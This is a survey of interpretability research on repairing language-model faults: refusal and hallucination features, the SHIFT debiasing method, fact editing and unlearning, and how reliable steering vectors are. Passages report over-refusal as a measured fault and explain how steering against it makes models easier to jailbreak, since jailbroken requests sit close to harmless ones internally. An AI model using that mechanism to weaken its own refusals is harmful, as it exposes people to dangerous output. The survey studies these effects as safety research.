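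On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every time. Changing the weights so that no component could write along that feature greatly reduced refusals. The direction is therefore sufficient and necessary for much of this behaviour, at least in that model. The effects were weaker in the other two models. The edits were very large, about twice the length of the activation, though random features at the same strength provided a control.

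Part of the mechanism is a set of attention heads in later layers of the smaller Gemma model, which copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature to a known name reduced their attention, and adding the known-entity feature increased it. The features therefore influence both whether the model declines to answer and whether it retrieves facts about the name.

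*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Default circuits cause the model to decline, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* reports that recognising a name inhibits them. On this account, the model may or may not recognise a name and, separately, may or may not have the requested fact, which gives four possible outcomes.

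| | The model has the fact | The model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises the name | Correct answer | Invented answer |
| It does not recognise the name | Unnecessary refusal | Appropriate refusal |

A model is therefore most likely to invent an answer when it represents a name as familiar but stores few facts about it. This diagnosis is more specific than "the model tends to hallucinate", which is roughly what a hallucination trait vector represents. It also explains why steering every prompt towards the unknown-entity feature is a bad repair: it would replace both invented and correct answers with refusals. Ferrando and colleagues made the model decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player in this way.

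The results from Gemma do not fully fit the default account. If recognition suppresses refusal, adding the known-entity feature should prevent most refusals, but it reduced them only slightly. Removing the unknown-entity feature had a much greater effect, so Gemma may rely more on an active signal that a name is unfamiliar. Alternatively, recognition may depend on several features, so that adding one is not enough.

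A better repair would detect cases in the top-right cell of the table and change only those. Ferrando and colleagues found a possible detector in an earlier Gemma chat model. One feature, active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, predicted whether an answer would be wrong before the model began it, with an AUROC of 0.73. Using this feature to decide when to steer the model towards declining would stop some invented answers but also block many correct ones, because in over a quarter of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the feature is more active before the correct one.

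### A feature for refusals but none for wrong answers

Kazei looked for internal differences between refusals and invented answers in Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The test consisted of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. They covered well-known facts, events after the models' training data ended, and obscure older facts, such as who won the Oscar for best actor in 1968. The obscure questions make it harder for a probe to predict errors just from whether a question is about a recent year.

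As a further control, Kazei compared each probe with classifiers given only features of the question, such as its words, subject and expected difficulty. In Qwen, the activations improved predictions of an answer's correctness by only 2.4 points. A correctness probe's high accuracy may therefore come mostly from features of the question. Activations helped more in predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, improving predictions by 7.4 points in Qwen and 16.3 in Gemma.

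Kazei then pushed Qwen's activation along this refusal direction once, at the last token of the prompt. Push sizes are relative to the activation's typical length. Each row covers 30 questions.

| Original response | Push of 1.2 away from refusal | Push of 0.9 towards refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | None opened like a refusal | 97% opened like a refusal; 30% were refusals |
| Refusal | 77% became wrong answers | All stayed refusals |
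| Correct answer | 93% stayed correct | 57% stayed correct |

Preventing refusals exposed almost no hidden knowledge, because the model mostly invented answers instead. Pushing towards refusal changed the first word far more reliably than the rest of the answer. Qwen usually refuses with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", but after writing "As" it can still make a claim. Forcing it to begin with "As", without changing the activations, turned about a third of the wrong answers into refusals, the same share as the push.

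The push is not good enough as a repair. If the rates in the table held for the whole benchmark, it would turn about 120 of Qwen's 402 wrong answers into refusals and lose about 100 of its 235 correct ones.

An SAE had one feature that was active on every refusal. Steering with it made all 30 of the wrong answers begin like refusals, at about half the strength that the probe direction needed. The two directions were 81 degrees apart, another case of very different vectors having the same effect. The feature was also active on 49% of the wrong answers, and it seems mainly to make the model write "As". It therefore marks how refusals start and is not evidence that the model knows what it doesn't know.

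The same search found no comparable feature for wrong answers. The features most typical of wrong answers concerned the topic, the phrasing of the question or the format of the reply. Kazei concludes that Qwen invents an answer by default when it lacks the fact, and needs a specific signal to refuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku has the reverse circuit, which refuses by default. Llama 3.2 3B seems closer to Claude, since it refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. The default may therefore depend on how developers train a model to handle gaps in its knowledge.

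The reversal is less certain than the steering results. Qwen refused only questions about recent events, and nearly all of those questions mention a year, whereas Ferrando and colleagues used unfamiliar names. Qwen might have one mechanism for recent dates and another for names. Kazei's failure to find the feature is also weak evidence on its own, because Kazei searched a single SAE, which was trained on the base model and captured only about half the variation in the activations.

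### One fault or several

Despite that weakness, other evidence suggests that false answers have several causes. Sadeghi and Becker's steering towards "I don't know" worked well when a model's wrong answers varied, but hardly at all when it kept repeating the same one. Guesses about a missing fact would probably vary, while a misconception or a wrongly stored fact would probably produce the same answer each time. Errors in counting and arithmetic have a different cause, because the model may have every fact it needs and still lose an intermediate result.

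The best evidence for a common factor comes from Llama 3.2 3B. Its activations improved predictions of correctness by 24.9 points on PopQA, a set of factual questions, compared with 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. When Kazei tested Llama's probe on a different set of questions, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the most common outcome. A larger Qwen model did little better than the small one, so Llama's size is unlikely to explain the difference. Kazei points instead to a stage of Llama's training that teaches the model to refuse questions it tends to get wrong.

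However, all three sets in that test consist of factual questions, where Azizian and colleagues also found that probes transferred best. Errors that share a signal may also need different repairs. A misconception and a missing fact could both leave the model uncertain, so one probe could detect both, but steering towards the truth can help only with the misconception. The natural repair for a wrongly stored fact is to edit it.

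Researchers could test whether false answers are a single fault by sorting a model's errors before trying to repair them. They would ask each question several times to separate stable errors from guesses, check whether the model can recognise the correct answer among alternatives, and group calculation errors separately. They could then apply inference-time intervention, gated steering towards refusal and ordinary prompting to every group. The same method should do best in every group if false answers are a single fault. If there are several faults, the average score on a mixed benchmark will depend mainly on which kinds of error its questions provoke.

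## Repairs that start from a circuit

Most of the repairs described so far begin with a direction, and researchers look for the mechanism behind it later, if at all. The C-ΔΘ edit for refusal instead first estimates which components matter, then uses that estimate to decide what to change. Researchers have also tried this approach on classifiers that rely on an irrelevant cue and on wrong or unwanted facts in a model's weights.

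### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses using a language model's activations, averaged over each short biography. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

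With activations from Pythia-70M, a very small model, the classifier mostly learned gender. It got the profession right in 61.9% of the test cases, but its answers matched the person's gender in 87.4%. Accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 24.4%.

A difference of means cannot repair this fault using the training data alone. Let p be 1 for a nurse and 0 for a professor, let g be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and suppose the activation is

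x = p·a + g·b + noise

where a is the profession direction and b is the gender direction. In the training data p always equals g, so

mean(nurses) − mean(professors) = a + b

mean(women) − mean(men) = a + b

The two lines compare the same two groups of people. If a = (2,0) and b = (0,3), both differences are (2,3). Ablating this direction moves the average female nurse from (2,3) to (0,0), where the average male professor is, so it removes profession along with gender. A more complex linear method would not help, because a = (1,3) and b = (1,0) would produce the same training data.

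The missing information has to come from somewhere else. A researcher could compute a gender direction from other text, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with pairs like "she" and "he", but would first have to suspect that gender was the problem.

### How SHIFT removes the cue

Marks and colleagues' method, SHIFT, gets the missing information from SAEs and from a person. The SAEs learn their features from general text, in which gender and profession vary separately. The method has five steps:

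1. Decompose the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, and the residual stream, into SAE features. Keep whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct as a separate error term.
2. Estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's loss, using attribution patching with integrated gradients. Keep the features with the largest effects.
3. Have a person read the texts on which each of these features is most active, look at the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to profession.
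4. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still at zero.

For Pythia, step 2 gave 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. For Gemma 2 2B, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. One feature they removed was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that was active on "nurse" and "RN".

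The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set in percent. The ideal figure for gender is 50.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
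| Without retraining, SHIFT alone | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The concept bottleneck is a classifier whose only inputs are the similarities between a biography's representation and a list of concept vectors. In the two rows that use balanced labels, the researchers removed the neurons or features that contributed most to predicting gender on balanced data, which SHIFT does not use.

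SHIFT with retraining did almost as well as training on balanced data. Retraining on biased data did not bring the bias back, presumably because the features that carried most of the gender information were still set to zero. On Gemma, SHIFT needed the retraining and did much worse than the concept bottleneck without it.

Choosing features by human judgement worked about as well as choosing them with the balanced labels. Using fine-grained features also mattered, since removing neurons worked poorly even with those labels. However, removing random features is a weak control because most SAE features are inactive on any given text.

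Marks and colleagues also estimate the connections between features, which turns the list into a sparse feature circuit. In a separate test on Pythia, they measured how well such circuits explain the choice between singular and plural verbs:

faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score of an empty circuit) / (score of the whole model − score of an empty circuit)

They scored the circuit by replacing each component outside it with that component's average value. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. But SHIFT uses only the list of features, not the connections between them, so its success is evidence for choosing features by their causal effect and not for tracing a full circuit.

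### Deleting the gendered words

The replication *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* found this test too easy to show that SHIFT is useful. Ten of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues removed from Pythia come from the embedding, before the first layer.

| Repair on Pythia | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 embedding features removed | 85.6% | 72.3% |
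| Only the other 45 features removed | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted from the training data, classifier on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The last repair needs no SAE. The researchers deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained an ordinary classifier on the edited text, which did as well as SHIFT with retraining. Accuracy was only 86.5% on layer 4, the layer Marks and colleagues used. A classifier trained on another model's embeddings reached 92.7% after the same deletion, so the task hardly requires a language model.

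Deleting words, like using a gender direction from other text, requires someone to know that gender is the unwanted cue. SHIFT's advantage is that it can reveal the cue. A developer could use steps 1 to 3 to diagnose the fault and then repair it by editing the training data. Such editing would not work for a cue that no list of words captures, such as whether an answer merely looks good to the person rating it. The replication recommends testing SHIFT on such problems, for instance by removing irrelevant features from reward models (models that score answers during training) to make the resulting chat models less sycophantic. It describes the more complex follow-up tests of SHIFT-like methods as promising but still fairly artificial.

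A later study, *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025), used a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. It removed SAE features to reduce demographic stereotypes and tested whether the model could still recognise demographic groups. Removing features chosen by their estimated causal effect reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model recognised names as accurately as before. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by correlation worked better.

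### Whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it

For stored facts, the argument has been about whether finding the relevant components helps at all. ROME, a well-known editing method, replaces a fact by changing one weight matrix in one MLP. Its developers chose the layer using causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the activations and the probability of "Seattle".
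2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the probability collapses.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns.

tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) / (original probability − noisy probability)

In this example, the original probability is 0.923 and the noisy one is 0.001. If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.46, their tracing effect would be about 0.5.

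Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work better at layers with a large tracing effect. They used ROME to replace each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, at nine layers. They measured success by how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

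ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so this version of the test left little variation for tracing to explain. The researchers therefore tried three other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five, and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing still explained at most 3.2 additional percentage points of the variation. It explained the most when the model had to answer correctly despite the noise, a task that copies the tracing procedure and has little practical use.

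Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers contribute. This is plausible because each layer adds to the same residual stream. On their account, causal tracing shows where the model's representations carry a fact, but not where a change would best control the answer.

### Editing the components that look a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the value of locating a fact depends on how researchers do it. They divide recall into two stages. In the lookup stage, MLPs add information about a person at the person's name, such as the sport an athlete plays. In the extraction stage, later components carry this information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer. (The attention heads that work with the known-entity features in Gemma belong to the second stage.)

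Causal tracing and attribution patching rank components by their effect on the output. Guo and colleagues call these methods output tracing and expect them to rank extraction components higher. For sports facts, attribution patching did point mainly to later MLPs in all three models, though causal tracing picked out some of the lookup MLPs, especially in Gemma 2 9B.

They found the lookup components in two ways. For the sports facts, they trained probes at every layer to predict which of three sports each of 1,567 athletes played, then chose the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose quickly, such as layers 2–7 in Gemma 7B. For CounterFact, a more varied set of facts that Hase and colleagues also used, they used path patching, which replaces the signal along one connection instead of a component's whole output. They first identified the components that affect the answer directly, then the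 MLPs that affect it through those components.

They then fine-tuned only the chosen components. The loss rewarded the new answer, correct answers to other facts, and accurate prediction of ordinary text. In a related experiment, they trained a model to forget which athletes play basketball. The multiple-choice questions offered four sports, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Components trained | Basketball, original prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | Other facts | MMLU |
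|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

After the edit based on attribution patching, the model never gave the right answer to the original prompt but still chose it in most multiple-choice questions. The lookup edit removed the fact in both formats. Training the whole model also removed it in both, with slightly more loss elsewhere, so in this case locating the fact with attribution patching was worse than not locating it.

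The lookup edit had a clearer advantage when Guo and colleagues changed the sports of 16 or 64 individual athletes. In multiple-choice questions, it produced the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than edits guided by causal tracing or training the whole model. On CounterFact, it was best or close to best on multiple-choice questions and paraphrases. But the approaches were about equal for reassigning every athlete in one sport to golf.

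Guo and colleagues also tested whether the edits hid facts or removed them. They retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. However, edits to the whole model, to all MLPs and to random components were competitive with the lookup edit. The other tasks do little to distinguish the methods, because no edited model relearned more than 7% on CounterFact, and every model relearned everything when all the athletes played the same sport.

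Probes also detected less of the old answer after lookup edits, particularly in early layers. For the sports facts, this evidence is partly circular because the researchers had used similar probes to choose those layers.

### How both results can hold

The two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Guo and colleagues confirm that output tracing is a poor guide to editing. Their positive result concerns components found by a different method, and it appears mostly in tests that Hase and colleagues did not use. A sketch of recall shows why the test matters:

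```

┌─► extraction ─► "plays the sport of ..."
name ─► lookup MLPs ─► sport in the residual ──┤
                       stream                  └─► other route ─► multiple-choice answer
```

Suppose a developer edits a model to change an athlete's sport from basketball to golf. Editing the extraction components can make the model complete the sentence with "golf", but the residual stream still carries "basketball", and a multiple-choice question can elicit it by the other route. Editing the lookup MLPs changes both answers. Hase and colleagues' main measure would count both edits as complete successes because it uses only the original prompt. They also checked paraphrases, but those had the same sentence-completion format.

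The papers also locate facts at different levels of detail. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing each fact separately shows where to edit it, while Guo and colleagues used the same lookup MLPs for every athlete. Hase and colleagues also found that a general rule, always editing an MLP in an early-to-middle layer, worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. Knowing the stage at which a model retrieves facts may therefore help even if tracing individual facts adds almost nothing.

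### Tests of localisation from 2025 and 2026

Later work gives more reason for caution. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) re-examined inference-time intervention, which steers the attention heads whose activations best predict truthful answers. Optimised edits at 16 of these heads worked far better than the original steering vectors, but optimised edits at 16 random heads were often just as effective. The chosen heads had therefore looked special partly because the original edits were weak.

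This weakens one of the better pieces of evidence for Potts's view that mechanistic knowledge improves steering. It also means that a successful edit does not show that a concept is located where the edit was made. The objection applies only partly to Guo and colleagues' result, because they also trained random components and random MLPs, which did worse in multiple-choice tests. However, they tuned the learning rate only for lookup, causal tracing and the whole model, and gave the random versions the settings from one of those. They report that the best learning rate is quite sensitive to the choice of components, so tuning the random versions separately might narrow the gap.

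A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing one localisation method with another shows only whether they agree. It provides a testbed in which researchers fix where the model will store certain data before training on them. They can then score an unlearning method on whether it finds the right parameters. *LACUNA* also cites a 2025 finding that success at unlearning has no causal relation to targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. However, a model with an imposed storage location may be easier to edit than one that learned its facts in the usual way.

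How cleanly a fact can be removed may depend on how much structure it shares with other facts, as well as on where it is located. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model and kept the data and the three unlearning algorithms the same. Each algorithm could remove the target facts with less damage to others when the model represented information more separately. If two facts rely on the same components, a precise map of those components will not be enough to separate them.

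Marks, Hase, Guo, Shan and their colleagues all ran their editing experiments on models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. It is unknown whether lookup edits keep their advantage in much larger models.

### Reading a circuit and a direction from the same vectors

*Circuit Fingerprints* proposes that researchers do not have to choose between circuits and directions, because both can be read from the same geometry. The hypothesis is that a model's representation of an answer, such as "Paris", reveals which components would produce it. To find the circuit that makes a model prefer "Paris" to "Rome", the researchers:

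1. Run each answer through the model on its own and subtract one final-layer activation from the other to get a direction d.
2. Run two contrasting prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and record the difference Δo in what each component writes.
3. Score each component by how much of that difference lies along d:

score = (Δo · d) / |d|

If d = (2,0), a head whose output differs by (1.5,0.5) scores 1.5, and an MLP whose output differs by (0,3) scores zero. That MLP could still matter by influencing a later head, so the method also works backwards through the model and credits earlier components for what they supply to later ones. The basic score resembles the one Siu and colleagues used for the refusal direction, but here the direction comes from the answers alone.

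The researchers tested the method on four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The tasks were verb agreement, multiple-choice questions, and deciding which of two people a sentence refers to. They measured how far each circuit's performance was from the full model's, where zero is a perfect match. Attribution patching with integrated gradients gave a smaller distance than the method did in all 11 combinations of model and task, but never by more than 0.08. These small differences are good evidence that geometry alone recovers much of a circuit, at least on simple tasks.

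Steering with the same directions also changed the output. On the sentences about two people, it lowered the probability of the correct answer to 0.014, close to the zero produced by activation patching. For emotions, the researchers took directions from instructions such as "Answer with joy" and steered 25 attention heads in Llama 3.2 1B. A separate classifier recognised the intended emotion in 69.8% of the steered texts, against 53.1% when the researchers put the instruction in the prompt instead. The results varied widely by emotion. Steering was much better than prompting for joy (87.8% against 49.0%) but much worse for anger (24.5% against 55.1%).

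*Circuit Fingerprints* takes successful steering as confirmation that the directions reflect real computational structure. Given the results with random heads, that inference needs a control that applies the same vectors at randomly chosen heads. The comparison with prompting also does not show whether these vectors are better than an ordinary difference of means.

The simplified method might also choose the wrong components for editing facts. It considers only the last token of the prompt, but models retrieve facts earlier in the prompt, at the name. It would therefore tend to find extraction components, and edits to those failed to carry over to multiple-choice questions in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

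### Labour, data and tools

The methods differ greatly in what they require before any repair begins.

| Method | Data | Tools | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT on Pythia | Biased biographies with labels; about 2 billion tokens of general text per SAE | 19 SAEs and integrated gradients | Judge 67 features |
| Deleting gendered words | The same biographies | An ordinary classifier | Identify the cue and list the words |
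| Causal tracing | Prompts with known answers | A run for each token position and layer | Little |
| Fact lookup, athletes | Names labelled by sport | A probe for each layer | Choose the layers where accuracy rises |
| Fact lookup, CounterFact | A correct and an incorrect answer for each fact | Two rounds of path patching | Identify extraction components and set a threshold |
| *Circuit Fingerprints* | Contrasting answers and prompts | Ordinary runs, without gradients | Choose how many heads to steer |

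Training SAEs takes a lot of compute but is done only once per model, and Marks and colleagues used publicly available ones for Gemma. Judging the features takes new work for every fault, and two people may label the same feature differently. The lookup method for athletes takes much less work, but it requires answers that fall into a few categories. Most facts don't have such answers, so CounterFact required path patching.

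## Reliability and side effects measured across many behaviours

Most of the studies so far examined one fault or a few related ones. Applying the same method to dozens of behaviours gives a better idea of what a developer can expect from a vector for a new fault.

### How often a vector has the opposite effect

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, computed difference-of-means vectors on 40 data sets covering personas, sycophancy, truthfulness and attitudes relevant to AI risk. They used chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Every question offered two answers, one of which showed the behaviour, and the researchers measured

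m = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. Each vector was added at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and a straight line was fitted to m across those strengths. A positive slope means the vector works as intended, while a negative slope means it pushes the model the wrong way.

An average slope can hide such reversals. If the slope is 3 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half, the average is 1, and the vector looks moderately effective. Tan and colleagues found that the slope varied widely within every data set and that in several data sets it was negative for almost half of the inputs. A negative slope does not always change the answer, because m may stay on the same side of zero. But a repair that pushes half of its cases the wrong way is unreliable, whatever its average score.

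Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. The researchers had balanced their examples so that the intended answer was "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No". Many vectors still worked much better for one letter or word than for the other, and the better one differed between data sets. Balancing removes the letter or word from the average difference, but it can't make the model respond equally to the vector for both answers. Matched examples are therefore necessary for a good vector, but not sufficient. In many data sets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

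Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though their effects were weaker on average. They transferred slightly better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback for repair, which usually aims for behaviour that the model does not show by itself. The same behaviours tended to be easy to steer in both models (a correlation of 0.77), so a test on one model gives some indication of the result in another.

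Rewriting the examples used to compute a steering vector does not seem to make it reliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven types of prompt for computing vectors. The vectors from all seven worked on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs, and no prompt type was clearly best. Vectors from different prompt types often pointed in different directions.

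Vectors worked better when the activations with and without the behaviour formed well-separated groups. Separation depends on the spread within each group as well as the distance between the two averages, so this result need not contradict *What Can We Actually Steer?*, which found almost no relation between steering success and that distance. For example, two groups whose averages are 2 apart hardly overlap if each has a standard deviation of 0.5, but groups 4 apart overlap heavily if each has a standard deviation of 4. A developer can measure separation before steering anything, along with the agreement between individual differences, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* recommends as a predictor.

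### Damage that capability tests miss

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three parts. General specificity concerns fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity concerns behaviour close to the target, such as refusing harmful requests when the target is over-refusal. Robust specificity concerns the same behaviour under unusual or adversarial prompts, such as jailbreaks.

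Goyal and Daumé tested five kinds of vector against over-refusal in four models. One was the false-refusal vector of Wang and colleagues, which leaves out most or all of the general refusal direction. The training examples for the other four included correct refusals, so that the vectors would preserve those refusals. The table shows rates for two of the five, calculated from the changes that Goyal and Daumé report. Each cell gives the original rate, then the rate with the difference-of-means vector, then the rate with the false-refusal vector. A response counts as safe if Llama Guard 2, a model that detects harmful content, does not flag it.

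| Model | Harmless but alarming requests answered | Safe responses to harmful requests | Safe responses to harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% → 58% / 100% | 97% → 93% / 94% | 55% → 27% / 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52% → 86% / 87% | 88% → 86% / 93% | 60% → 44% / 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% → 95% / 92% | 95% → 87% / 96% | 92% → 77% / 83% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35% → 54% / 55% | 92% → 96% / 96% | 60% → 44% / 50% |

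The false-refusal vector reduced over-refusal in every model and hardly changed responses to plain harmful requests, but it made all four models easier to jailbreak (last column). The difference of means made them slightly easier still to jailbreak.

A jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless. In Qwen, the activations for jailbroken requests lay close to those for harmless ones, so a small push towards compliance could be enough to make the model comply with them. For example, a model might refuse when some score exceeds 3.5, with a plain harmful request scoring 6 and a jailbroken one scoring 4. An edit that lowers both scores by 1 would make the model comply with the jailbroken request but still refuse the plain one. A test on plain harmful requests, where nearly every response is safe before the edit, would not detect the lost refusal.

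This cannot be the whole explanation, because another of the five vectors reduced safety under jailbreaks while making Llama 3.1 8B answer fewer harmless requests. The researchers had trained this vector directly to make the desired responses more likely. The share of harmless but alarming requests that the model answered fell by 21 points, and its safety under jailbreaks fell by 19 points.

Capability tests showed almost no sign of these side effects, as scores on MMLU and GSM8K mostly did not change significantly. The exception was the directly trained vector, which cut Qwen's score from 62% to 33% on MMLU and from 19% to 2% on GSM8K. Goyal and Daumé saw a similar pattern when they steered models to rely on a supplied document over their own memory. The models did so more often, but irrelevant text also misled them more easily. A developer could test against jailbreaks when tuning a vector's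 strength, though this may not protect against new kinds of attack.

Side effects also occur much further from the target. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to three models and measured the results on 17 data sets. These covered harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. The researchers steered the models to comply with harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and summarised the changes everywhere else as

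entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

Squaring the changes keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out. If four scores change by +10, −10, 0 and 0 points, the average change is zero, but the entanglement is about 7.

Steering affected reasoning least, with entanglement below 2% in all cases. Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, by over 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5% in the other two models. Steering models to comply with harmful requests also made them more sycophantic. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Gating the vector did not reliably reduce these side effects. In Llama, using a gated vector to discourage contradicting the prompt also partially jailbroke the model and made it far more likely to endorse prejudiced statements.

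In Tang and colleagues' experiments, training with a hallucination vector made models refuse more. Both studies therefore found a link between hallucination and refusal, but with opposite signs. Their vectors and methods differ too much to say why. For now, developers have to measure such side effects on each model.

No method was consistently the most specific. Siu and colleagues divided each method's improvement on the target behaviour by its entanglement, so a higher ratio means fewer side effects for the same gain. They compared directional ablation, which sets the component along a direction to zero, with affine editing, which sets it to a typical value. Affine editing is similar to the remedy suggested for the ablated politeness example.

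| Target and method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests: ablation | — | 6.50 | 4.48 |
| Complying with harmful requests: affine editing | 5.96 | 7.72 | 9.40 |
| Less bias: ablation | 5.22 | 5.46 | 6.76 |
| Less bias: affine editing | 2.00 | 4.08 | 2.09 |
| Less hallucination: best of the five methods | 0.04 | 1.71 | 1.16 |

Affine editing was better for refusal and worse for bias. For hallucination, most methods changed other behaviours more than they improved the target. The ratios are only a rough guide, because entanglement counts improvements as well as losses, and a change in political views has no correct direction. The two methods edit different numbers of layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of value.

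### Whether SAE features are more specific

If a difference of means disturbs other behaviours because it mixes several properties, a single SAE feature might do less damage. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this with 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. Steering with any of them at strengths between −5 and 5 left general knowledge mostly intact, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range.

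Within the safe range, some features had large effects outside their apparent subject. Raising a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration itself. A feature's label describes the texts on which it is active, and Anthropic points out that this does not guarantee a matching effect on the output.

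Two features did better. Turning up the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without reducing accuracy on the bias test. A "neutrality" feature had similar benefits but slightly reduced accuracy. Both would be reasonable candidates for a repair, though the tests used only multiple-choice questions and the scores were noisy.

The study did not test difference-of-means vectors, so it can't show whether they are more or less specific than feature steering. In a small preliminary test, changing the prompt was about as effective and specific as feature steering. Anthropic suggested that precise steering may require knowing how features interact in circuits. CircuitSteer later tried a simple version of this idea, with mixed results.

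*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) directly compared how well different methods could detect a concept in new text and how well they could steer a model to include it in its answers. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from the labels of SAE features, with 500 from each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The methods that learn from examples used 144 generated responses per concept, half of which contained the concept. The detection test included hard cases that used a related word in a different sense.

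A language model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero. A vector that adds a concept but makes the text incoherent therefore gets no credit.

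The difference of means was among the best methods for detection. Prompting was the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features did worse than the difference of means on both tasks. Wu and colleagues trained one vector for both detection and steering, and it was the only vector competitive with prompting and fine-tuning at steering.

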